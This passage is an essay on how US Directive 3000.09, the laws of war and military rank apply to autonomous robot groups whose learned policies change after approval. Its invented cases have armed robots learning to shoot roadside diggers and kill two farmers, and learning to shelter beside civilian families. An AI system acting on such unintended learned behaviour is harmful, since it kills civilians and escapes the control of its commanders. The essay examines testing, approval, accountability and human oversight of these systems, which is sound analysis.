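Directive 3000.09 would require designers of these robot groups to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase still lacks a clear definition. The directive could therefore permit a weapon that fires without human approval, provided that people exercised enough judgement when they designed it, planned the mission and switched it on.

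The limits on time and area are more exact. The robots must complete an engagement within a period and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. A robot that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it would have to stop, unlike the evacuation vehicle in its fail-safe mode.

Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and feedback on what the system is doing. The directive does not require a constant radio link. It treats weapons that a person can interrupt mid-engagement as one kind of autonomous weapon, so other kinds are possible.

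Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

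Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any other weapon if there is an urgent military need.

### When a learned change needs new tests or a new approval

After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive requires that "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation) to make sure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The directive does not use the words "machine learning", but the Congressional Research Service has used machine learning as an example of a change that would require new tests. Retraining changes the software, so it counts as a change whether engineers do it overnight or the robot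 does it in the field.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, largely decides how much testing is "appropriate". The testers must look for new "operating states", and the director can order extra tests of each one. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". This probably means modes such as searching, attacking and returning, but a loose reading could include every number in a neural network, so that each night's training would create a new state.

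Changes in how a system moves between these modes may require operational tests of the whole system. If an update makes the robots fire at people they would previously have ignored, they now switch from searching to attacking under new conditions, which seems to be the sort of change the rule is meant to cover. But an engineer could object that the robots were always able to make that switch, so the list of permitted moves hasn't changed. The rule suits software with programmed modes but is hard to apply to a learned policy.

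The weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that it falls outside the scope of their approval. The directive gives no examples or threshold. The table is one reading of how it would apply to the armed village robots.

| What changed | New tests? | New legal review? | New senior approval? |
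|---|---|---|---|
| The robots cross rubble faster | Yes, mainly of the safety features | A brief check | Probably not |
| Three robots act as decoys | Yes, including the risk to people nearby | Yes, if civilians could be near the decoys | Only if the approval assumed that the robots stay together |
| The robots fire at a new category of people | Yes, probably of the whole system | Yes | Yes |
| The software is the same, but the robots move from open country to a city | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the approval covered only open country |

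Outsiders cannot check this reading against past decisions. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

Frequent updates would strain even a lenient reading. At ten test missions a day, the run of about 300 without a failure that Fury would need takes a month, so a robot group with a new policy every week would never complete its tests. The directive encourages simulation, which is much faster, but simulated tests can miss the same things that the simulated training missed. It also wants systems that engineers can reprogram quickly to correct bad behaviour. Speed is useful there, but a hurried correction is itself a change that somebody has to test. (The X-62A's engineers revised its agents between flights, but they had test pilots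 on board.)

If a robot group's policy changes during a mission, the group could comply with the directive only if the learning process itself were tested and approved, with fixed limits on what it may alter. Officials could reasonably let the robots adjust their routes and spacing in the field, but it is hard to see how they could approve changes to whom the robots shoot.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

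President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ended on 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes the memorandum's aim of adopting "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

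As of early December, there was no public sign of a new version of the directive, so nobody outside the government can know what it changes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November on a planned headquarters for the military's drone efforts but does not mention the directive. The Pentagon intends to nominate a commander for the headquarters by 7 January 2027 and have it working by 1 October.

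The Pentagon may have revised Directive 3000.09 without publishing the revision. It did this with its targeting doctrine in April, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In the doctrine, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current systems, but it does not establish what the military plans for later ones.

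Another clue is a memo on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. Lawyers must finish most reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If the new directive applied that rule to learned policies, someone would still have to test each update for new risks.

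Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the president's order (Gallego 2026). He feared that a rushed revision would weaken testing and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. An ally that suffered such an accident might close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent this, whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was working to limit civilian harm. His concern about manipulation applies more strongly to robots that learn in the field, because an enemy could influence what they learn as well as what they detect.

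The argument for revising Directive 3000.09 more often is that the Pentagon must revisit it only every ten years, so it will fall behind software that changes monthly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports yearly reviews and proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover orchestrators, the software that assigns targets to drones, as well as the drones themselves. An update to an orchestrator such as Fury could then need approval even if no drone had changed. This extension is sensible because a single update could alter the behaviour of a whole fleet. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also argues for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure.

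CSIS adds that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from each engagement. But the same paper also states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest. The evidence for urgency is therefore weaker than the warning suggests. CSIS recommends experiments on American training grounds, where a mistake would do much less harm than in combat, and Gallego's letter contains no reason to object to that.

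Congress might settle some of these points by law. The Arms Control Association reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the existing review process into statute. The draft would require a way to intervene or to end an attack, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds this year. After such a cut, the office could not retest many weapons every time they learned a new behaviour.

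### Responsible command over robots

International law adds duties that a Pentagon directive cannot remove. Suppose engineers retrain the armed village robots on recordings of recent fighting. In many of the recordings, people digging beside a road were laying mines. The robots learn this pattern without anyone noticing, and they sometimes fire at anyone digging beside a road. They kill two farmers clearing a roadside ditch.

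The Hague Regulations of 1907 apply the laws of war to militias as well as armies, if "a person responsible for his subordinates" commands them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, makes a similar demand of all armed forces. They must be under a command that is responsible for the conduct of its subordinates, and must have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. (The United States has not ratified the protocol, but most of its allies have.)

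In law the robots are better understood as weapons, and the captain's subordinates are the soldiers who operate, maintain and retrain them. A robot does resemble a subordinate in that it receives an order, works out how to carry it out and may do something its commander did not expect. But these treaties assume subordinates who can understand a legal duty, refuse a plainly criminal order and be punished if they do not. A robot might be able to refuse such an order in a limited way, but it cannot be punished.

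An update to the robots does not break the rule on responsible command as long as the captain still commands the soldiers. The rule is harder to satisfy if a contractor sends the update overnight and the captain can neither inspect nor reject it. The contractor's engineers may not be under military discipline, and the captain would be responsible for the robots without controlling the most important thing about them, their behaviour. An officer in the chain of command should therefore have the right to approve or reject each update and be able to restore the previous version.

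### Legal review of a weapon that has changed

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not specify when a modified weapon counts as new, but 2006 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross includes weapons modified after an earlier review. US policy imposes a similar duty, because Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modifications.

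The update in the example needs a review because it changed whom the robots fire at. A learned change can also raise a legal problem without affecting the weapon or its targets. Suppose the enemy's drones rarely attack near civilians. In training, the robots might learn to stay beside families on the road because they survive longer there. The law forbids using civilians to shield military objects, but a lawyer who examined only the gun and the aiming software would miss the problem.

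Lawyers cannot read a neural network and find a rule about digging, so their review is only as good as the tests it relies on. If no test included a person with a shovel, a careful lawyer could have approved last week's update. If a policy learns during a mission, lawyers could review only the limits on what it may learn, and those limits would have to include a ban on changing how it selects targets.

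### What the commander should have known

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control. Three things must be true. The commander knew about the crimes or should have known; failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them for investigation; and the crimes resulted from a failure to control the forces properly. (The United States is not a party to this treaty either.)

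The farmers' deaths do not fit this article well, because it requires a crime by someone else. The court tries only people, and most crimes in its statute require intent and knowledge, which a machine cannot have in the legal sense. If a technician knew what the robots had learned and sent them out to kill farmers, that would be a crime by a subordinate, and the captain might be liable for failing to prevent it. If nobody knew, there may have been no crime for the captain to prevent.

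A captain who did know could be guilty directly, without Article 28. Intent under the Rome Statute includes awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Suppose tests show that the robots wrongly fire at one digger in 50, and they will pass 200 diggers in a month. The chance of at least one wrongful attack that month is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The captain could plausibly deny knowing that the robots would fire at any particular farmer, but a court that considered the whole month would find it much easier to conclude that the captain knew a wrongful attack would occur.

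The negligent captain is the difficult case because "should have known" covers carelessness about soldiers' crimes, but the statute has no general equivalent for carelessness about one's own weapons. National law can cover some of these cases. For example, a US court-martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty.

Past cases about human troops offer some guidance in any such inquiry. General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines, said broken communications had kept him from learning of his troops' massacres in 1945. An American military commission convicted him anyway. In 2018 the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country. Distance and poor communications are therefore relevant, but they don't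 excuse a commander who could have done more to find out.

Finding out what a learned policy will do mostly means testing it. If the robots wrongly fire in one digging scene out of 50, a test with ten such scenes has an 18% chance of revealing the fault, and a test with 150 has a 95% chance. The captain could not be expected to choose the scenes personally, but should have known about the update, asked what it had changed, and kept the robots away from farmers until somebody could answer. After a first wrongful shooting, or even a report that the robots had aimed at someone with a shovel, the captain's ignorance would be much harder to defend.

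Sometimes the information might not exist. In October the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a robot group, its commander has little chance of discovering a learned fault before it hurts someone. The blame should then extend to the officials who fielded the group without monitoring.

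### What remains of the duty to punish

When soldiers commit a crime, their commander must punish them or refer the matter to authorities who can. Retraining or scrapping a robot is not punishment, because a robot cannot suffer a loss. Retraining does serve one purpose of punishment, which is to prevent the act from being repeated. It can do this for every robot in the group, while a prison sentence cannot guarantee it for soldiers.

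Quick retraining can destroy evidence. If engineers overwrite the policy on Saturday, investigators may never be able to reproduce Friday's decision. The captain should first stop every robot that carries the same policy, including those in other units. Engineers need to save the exact version of the policy, the training recordings and the sensor data before they repair anything. The captain must report the deaths, and investigators should look at the people involved, such as an engineer who ignored a failed test or an officer who released the update without reading the results. If one of them committed a crime, the duty to punish applies in full.

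### The responsibility gap

Sometimes an investigation will find that everyone acted reasonably. The engineers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do after it leaves them, so it seems unfair to blame them. The commander cannot foresee it either, and punishing the machine makes no sense. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. Sparrow argued that somebody must be justly accountable for deaths in war, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

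Hepworth and colleagues give the usual reply, that people chose to build and use the machine. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon among civilians is responsible for taking that risk, even without knowing which civilian would die. Directive 3000.09 also takes this view, since it requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

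This answers Sparrow when the risk was foreseeable. Engineers know that training can produce unwanted habits, so "nobody predicted this habit" is a poor excuse for weak tests. The answer is less convincing when many people each made a small and reasonable decision. The senior officials approved the weapon, the testers ran 150 scenes, the lawyers relied on the tests, and the captain kept to the approved area. They would have to explain those decisions, but probably no court would convict any of them.

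Nobody may be criminally responsible when an ordinary weapon causes harm either, for example if a carefully maintained missile fails and hits a house. Learning makes such cases more common, because a weapon's behaviour when it kills can differ from the behaviour somebody approved. The difference is small when the learned policy is frozen after testing, and largest when it changes during a mission. Armed forces can therefore reduce the difference by restricting what a weapon may learn after approval.

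Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The farmers' families could therefore have a claim against the state even if no individual had committed a crime. Compensation would not satisfy everyone who wants a person held responsible for the deaths, but it would give the state a reason to test its robots properly.

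### The UN talks

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing special rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without deciding to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, member states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts had agreed on elements of such an instrument before the conference.

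About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Decisions need consensus among the convention's 128 parties, so a single objection can block one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" because the states had at least agreed to draft something. The Red Cross committee regretted the missed opportunity.

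The committee wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. The ban on targeting people would rule out the armed village robots, and the ban on unpredictable weapons could also rule out a weapon that learns during a mission, depending on how the treaty defined "unpredictable". Until states agree on a text, the existing law of war applies to these weapons, and each government decides for itself when a robot that has learned something new needs another review.

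## Whether military rank can fit a learning robot

When enemy fire kills a platoon's lieutenant, the platoon sergeant takes over because everyone knows who comes next. A robot group that loses its leader while out of radio contact also needs a successor. In *How to Train Your AI Soldier Robots*, Hamilton (2020), a physicist at the RAND Corporation, imagines an enemy spotting and attacking several hundred underwater robots as they swim up a river. One of the robots will probably have to decide whether the group retreats, and the others need to know that its order is legitimate. Hamilton expects that commanding robots with new behaviours will require ranks and doctrine, but that these will not be enough. He leaves open how a robot rank structure would relate to the human one.

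The river robots need an agreed order of succession, but rank does a good deal more than that for people.

### Rank and appointment

Rank is a person's grade in a force, which they keep when they change posts. An appointment is a post and the authority attached to it. Suppose a captain who commands an infantry company moves to a staff job at brigade headquarters. The captain keeps the same rank but can no longer order the company across a river. The lieutenant who runs the company until a new commander arrives can give that order without being promoted.

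American law also separates rank from command. Section 741 of title 10 of the US Code ranks officers of the same grade by the date they reached it, but section 749 lets the president give one of them command regardless of that order. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an officer who outranks the accused but is below them in the chain of command is not their superior for the offence of wilful disobedience, if both belong to the same service.

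Rank serves five main purposes in a human force. It sets an order of precedence, so people know who takes over. It signals competence and experience, since a major has usually served for years, passed courses and satisfied several promotion boards. It makes a person eligible for certain posts. It supports the duty to obey, which recruits start learning in their first week. It also ties authority to somebody the force can punish, if necessary by taking the rank away.

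### Five functions and a learned policy

Engineers can replace a robot's learned policy overnight or copy it to a thousand machines, and the policy may be excellent at one task and poor at another. The table shows whether each function of rank can apply to such a robot.

| What rank does | New policy overnight | Same policy on 1,000 machines | Good at one task, poor at the next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
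| Sets precedence and succession | The order stands, but the senior machine may behave differently | All are equal, so something else must break the tie | The next in line may be wrong for the task | Survives as a list for one mission |
| Signals competence | The record describes software that is gone | One record covers every machine | A single grade hides the weakness | Fails |
| Makes the holder eligible for posts | Eligibility should lapse | All 1,000 qualify at once | Each task needs its own approval | Survives as a licence for one version and task |
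| Supports the duty to obey | No effect | No effect | No effect | A robot never needed it |
| Ties authority to someone punishable | There is nobody to punish | The same | The same | Fails |

Competence is the least sound reason to give a robot rank, though it is the most tempting. A captain changes slowly, so ten good years are evidence of how he or she will perform next week, but a learning robot may change much faster. Officers also perform better in some settings than others, but one who has led a company well in the desert will still be able to read a map in a forest. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can produce confident but wrong results in another. A high rank would make such a mistake worse by encouraging soldiers to believe the result.

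Promoting individual robots would also reward luck. Suppose 1,000 robots carry the same policy, which succeeds in half of its missions. After ten missions each, about one robot will have succeeded in all ten, because 1,000 × 0.5¹⁰ is 0.98. That robot has a perfect record, but its chance of succeeding next time is still 50%. The useful record is the policy's, because it covers all 10,000 missions and gives the success rate to within about one percentage point, if the missions were independent. Each robot still needs its own maintenance record, since some motors wear out sooner than others. Promoting the policy instead would raise the rank of all 1,000 robots at once.

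Copying a policy between robots also weakens succession. When a sergeant replaces a dead lieutenant, a different person reassesses whatever killed the lieutenant. A robot with the same policy as the lost leader will probably choose the same street. Hamilton suggests keeping a library of different learned behaviours, trained on somewhat different simulations, so that the robots in a unit do not all respond alike. A commander could then put a robot with a different policy second in line, provided somebody had tested that policy too.

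Robots do not need a habit of obedience, because their software can check whether an order carries a valid credential. Demotion cannot serve as punishment, because a robot has no pay, standing or career to lose.

### Replacing the lead robot

The following case is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The eight village robots, again unarmed, are on their way to the bridge when the enemy drone destroys their lead robot at 07:40. There are three candidates to replace it:

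- Robot 2 carries version 4 of the policy. In 300 tests of leading a group through streets, version 4 brought enough robots through in 270, or 90%.
- Robot 6 carries version 5, which engineers loaded last night. It has succeeded in 19 of 20 quick trials in simulation, or 95%, but has not completed the required tests.
- A lieutenant 20 kilometres away understands the mission best, but only about one message in three gets through.

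Suppose the robots have fixed ranks based on length of service. Robot 6, the oldest, is a sergeant, and robot 2 is a corporal. The lieutenant does not answer, so robot 6 takes over as the senior robot present. It gained its seniority while running earlier versions, so its length of service is no evidence of how well version 5 performs. Version 5 may well be better, but its 19 successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%, whereas version 4's longer record narrows its rate to between about 86% and 93%.

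The force could instead reset a robot's rank after every update. Robot 2 would then lead, which is better for these streets. But it would still be a corporal when the group reached the river, where nobody has tested version 4 as a leader.

Now suppose the robots have no ranks. Before the mission, the lieutenant signs an authorization that allows robots carrying version 4 to lead the group from the village to the bridge until 08:30, and lists robots 2, 3 and 5 as successors, in that order. When the group loses its leader, robot 2 takes over at once. Robot 6 may follow but not lead. If the link returns, the lieutenant can confirm robot 2, choose another leader or call the group back. If a truck drives away from the bridge, robot 2 cannot lead a pursuit, because the authorization covers only the move to the bridge.

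This arrangement can leave the group without a leader. If another blocked street delays the robots until 08:31, robot 2 loses its authority within sight of the bridge. If the drone destroys robots 2, 3 and 5, the others have to wait for a lieutenant they may not be able to reach. The lieutenant could, in advance, allow an extra 15 minutes when the link is down and let any surviving robot lead the others home the way they came. The main advantage of fixed rank is that it would always produce a leader, but it would do so even when no robot present was fit to lead.

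This kind of authority also depends on knowing which version a robot is running. If robot 2 changed its policy on the spot after losing its leader, it would no longer be running version 4, so its authority would end, as it could under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture.

### The case for a robot grade

Some officers would find the question odd, because a tank is equipment and only its crew have ranks. This view fits the law, since NATO's definition reserves command for members of the armed forces, and it discourages soldiers from treating a machine as a comrade whose judgement they should respect. But a tank does not start directing other tanks when their commander dies, whereas a lead robot might direct seven others, so the force still has to decide which machine takes over. It can do that with a list of successors, so the need for a hierarchy is not a good argument for grades.

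Stress is a better argument for using rank. A soldier under fire who has not slept for two days cannot study a grant of authority that specifies a software version, a route and an expiry time. "Follow the sergeant" is easy to remember, and the soldier has practised it for years. Any replacement for rank has to be nearly as simple to use.

The force could keep the details in software and mark the current leader on the soldiers' displays with a name such as "Bridge Lead". When another robot took over, the name would move to that robot. Soldiers could then identify the one leader by a familiar name without assuming that the same robot would lead tomorrow. A lamp on the robot would be simpler, but it would also help the enemy target the leader.

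A third possibility is to create a new grade. American forces already have separate grades for warrant officers, who are mostly technical specialists, so a robot grade outside the main ladder is conceivable. It could give a robot precedence over other robots but not over people. However, a grade carries over from one post to the next, so it does not suit a policy that may last less than a week. A new kind of appointment would fit better, because it can begin and end with a task. "Bridge Lead" already works as an appointment, though it is not called one, and the officer who makes it remains responsible for the choice.

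### Soldiers under a machine's direction

If a robot held the rank of sergeant, a private might have to obey it. Military writers often compare a team of people and machines to a centaur, with the human as the head that directs the machine's strength. In a 2023 article, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke proposed a more likely model, the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. In a minotaur team, the AI makes the decisions and people carry them out.

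Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College and Sparrow then studied what American military cadets thought of such teams. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko reports that training can bring cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare. He says they could come to trust it about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. By contrast, he says, military culture has taught senior officers to support systems they do not trust.

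The study is evidence about the cadets' attitudes, so it cannot show that they would cross open ground because a machine directed them to, or that they would be right to do so. Henschke separates whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust, and warns that trust is dangerous when it becomes an unquestioning attitude. If training can make people willing to follow a machine's directions, a force could make them willing to follow a bad system as well as a good one.

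Two other studies deal with AI as an adviser. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, he asked them to judge descriptions of an AI system and varied its features to estimate the effect of each one. He varied nine features, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. A non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight each increased officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. Differences in rank had only a limited effect.

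*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment that compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public. The cadets were better at matching their trust in an algorithm's advice to the trust it deserved. This is encouraging for teams in which a machine makes suggestions, but the skill would be of little use under a robot sergeant, because soldiers would have a duty to obey its orders and could not reject them as they can reject advice.

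Civilians would also have to accept computers commanding soldiers. Sparrow imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint why they are there and hearing, "A computer told me to be here." He thinks such answers would badly damage an occupying force's chances of winning over the population. He adds that a computer cannot explain to a grieving relative why their son is dead.

A lead robot's authority should therefore cover other robots only. If robot 2 calculates that a nearby platoon should leave the square, it can send the platoon a warning and a suggested route, and the platoon's sergeant then decides whether to give the order. In an emergency this adds a few seconds' delay. Soldiers would no doubt often act on the warning at once, as they do when a smoke alarm sounds, but the robot does not need to outrank them for that.

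### Dogs, elephants and their handlers

Armies have long used trained animals that act partly on their own, and have sometimes given them rank. American custom places a military dog one grade above its handler, so a handler who mistreats the dog is supposedly mistreating a superior. The US Marine Corps made a staff sergeant of Reckless, a mare that carried ammunition in the Korean War. These honorary ranks express affection and encourage good treatment, but they give the animals no authority over lower-ranking troops.

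A working animal's handler holds the real authority over it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes the same role for people who work with autonomous military AI whose workings they cannot inspect. It criticises the comparison of human-AI teams to centaurs because a centaur is a fusion of human and animal. These people will often manage and broadly direct the AI without controlling it from moment to moment, much as a handler sends a dog to search a building and watches how it behaves.

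*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) goes further back, to elephants and their drivers, called mahouts. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged the Greek city of Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his elephants. The elephants panicked and the siege failed. Antigonus then housed his elephants with pigs so that the elephants would get used to them. In machine-learning terms, pigs had been missing from the elephants' training, and he added them.

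During a campaign in India in 1023, saboteurs drugged the water of elephants belonging to Mahmud, founder of the Ghaznavid Empire. The elephants rampaged through the camp and Mahmud ordered his men to kill them, but the mahouts regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover. The mahouts had far less authority than Mahmud, but they saved the elephants because they knew how those particular animals behaved, which no rank could have taught them.

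Feldman and colleagues want "AI Operators" with similar knowledge, who would watch for patterns in the behaviour of autonomous weapons and judge how well the weapons were working. They also mention an old legal principle that makes the owner or handler of an animal known to be dangerous responsible if it injures someone. The principle would suit a robot that has already aimed at a person holding a shovel, because it gives the robot's handler a reason to act on warning signs instead of waiting for an injury.

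The comparison with a dog fails when the robot's policy changes. A handler who has spent a year with a dog knows how it behaves when tired or frightened, and the dog will behave much the same tomorrow. An update can make most of a robot handler's experience obsolete overnight, though the robot looks the same and has the same name. The legal principle also becomes harder to apply, because the update may have removed last month's dangerous behaviour and introduced a new one.

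Dogs are also more familiar than learned policies. Even a new handler can guess a lot about a strange dog from other dogs, whereas two robots of the same model may have trained on different rewards and share few habits. A dog's mistakes also have limited effects, because a confused dog may bite the wrong person but does not pass its confusion to a thousand other dogs or assign them targets.

A handler's qualification should name the policy version as well as the type of robot. An hour of exercises might be enough to renew it after a minor update, but after a major one the handler should work with the robots again on a training range before taking them anywhere dangerous. This would slow down updates, but handlers need to recognise unusual behaviour to supervise the robots well.

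### New posts for people

Armed forces have started to change human careers instead of giving robots ranks. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) announces a specialisation called 49B. Its officers are to receive graduate-level training and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems, including battlefield robots. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the army created the specialisation on 31 October 2025 and invited officers with a few years' service to apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026. The army planned to move the first group into 49B by the end of September 2026 and is considering opening the field to warrant officers.

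The 49B label describes a specialisation, so a captain who joins remains a captain. The label alone does not authorise anyone to approve a robot's new policy. A commander would have to appoint a particular 49B officer to test updates and decide which versions may lead which tasks. Human rank would then be useful for accountability, because the officer would answer to a superior and could damage their record or lose their career by approving an update without reading the test results.

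These officers may be few and stationed far from the robots. A specialist at division headquarters can compare the test results of two versions but will not notice that robot 6 has begun to hesitate at doorways, though the soldier who works with it every day might. That soldier needs a way to have the robot withdrawn from the lead until someone has looked at it, even if the specialist has a higher rank.

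Hamilton expects planners, maintainers and logistics staff in robot units to spend much of their time learning to train and maintain machines. He also wants robot units to operate continuously on test ranges, partly so that commanders learn what their robots can do. Generals have always had to learn this about their troops, but they already knew a lot about human beings.

Ken Payne, of King's College London, expects machines eventually to take over much of the leadership of small units in combat because they act too fast for people to direct them, though he calls this vision speculative and distant. Today's senior officers gained their experience of leadership by rising through a steep, competitive pyramid of posts. Payne worries about what future officers will not learn if robots fill the lowest posts.

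Lushenko describes a US Army War College exercise in which a class split into three groups. One planned without AI, another used it to check for anything they had missed, and the third used it from the start to write a policy. When the groups compared notes, the lesson was that people need experience and expertise to recognise when the AI is wrong. Lushenko wants officers at every grade from lieutenant to colonel to learn to plan without AI before they use it. The same ought to apply to leading robots. A lieutenant who has never moved a platoon through a village without robots will find it hard to judge whether one is fit to lead the way.
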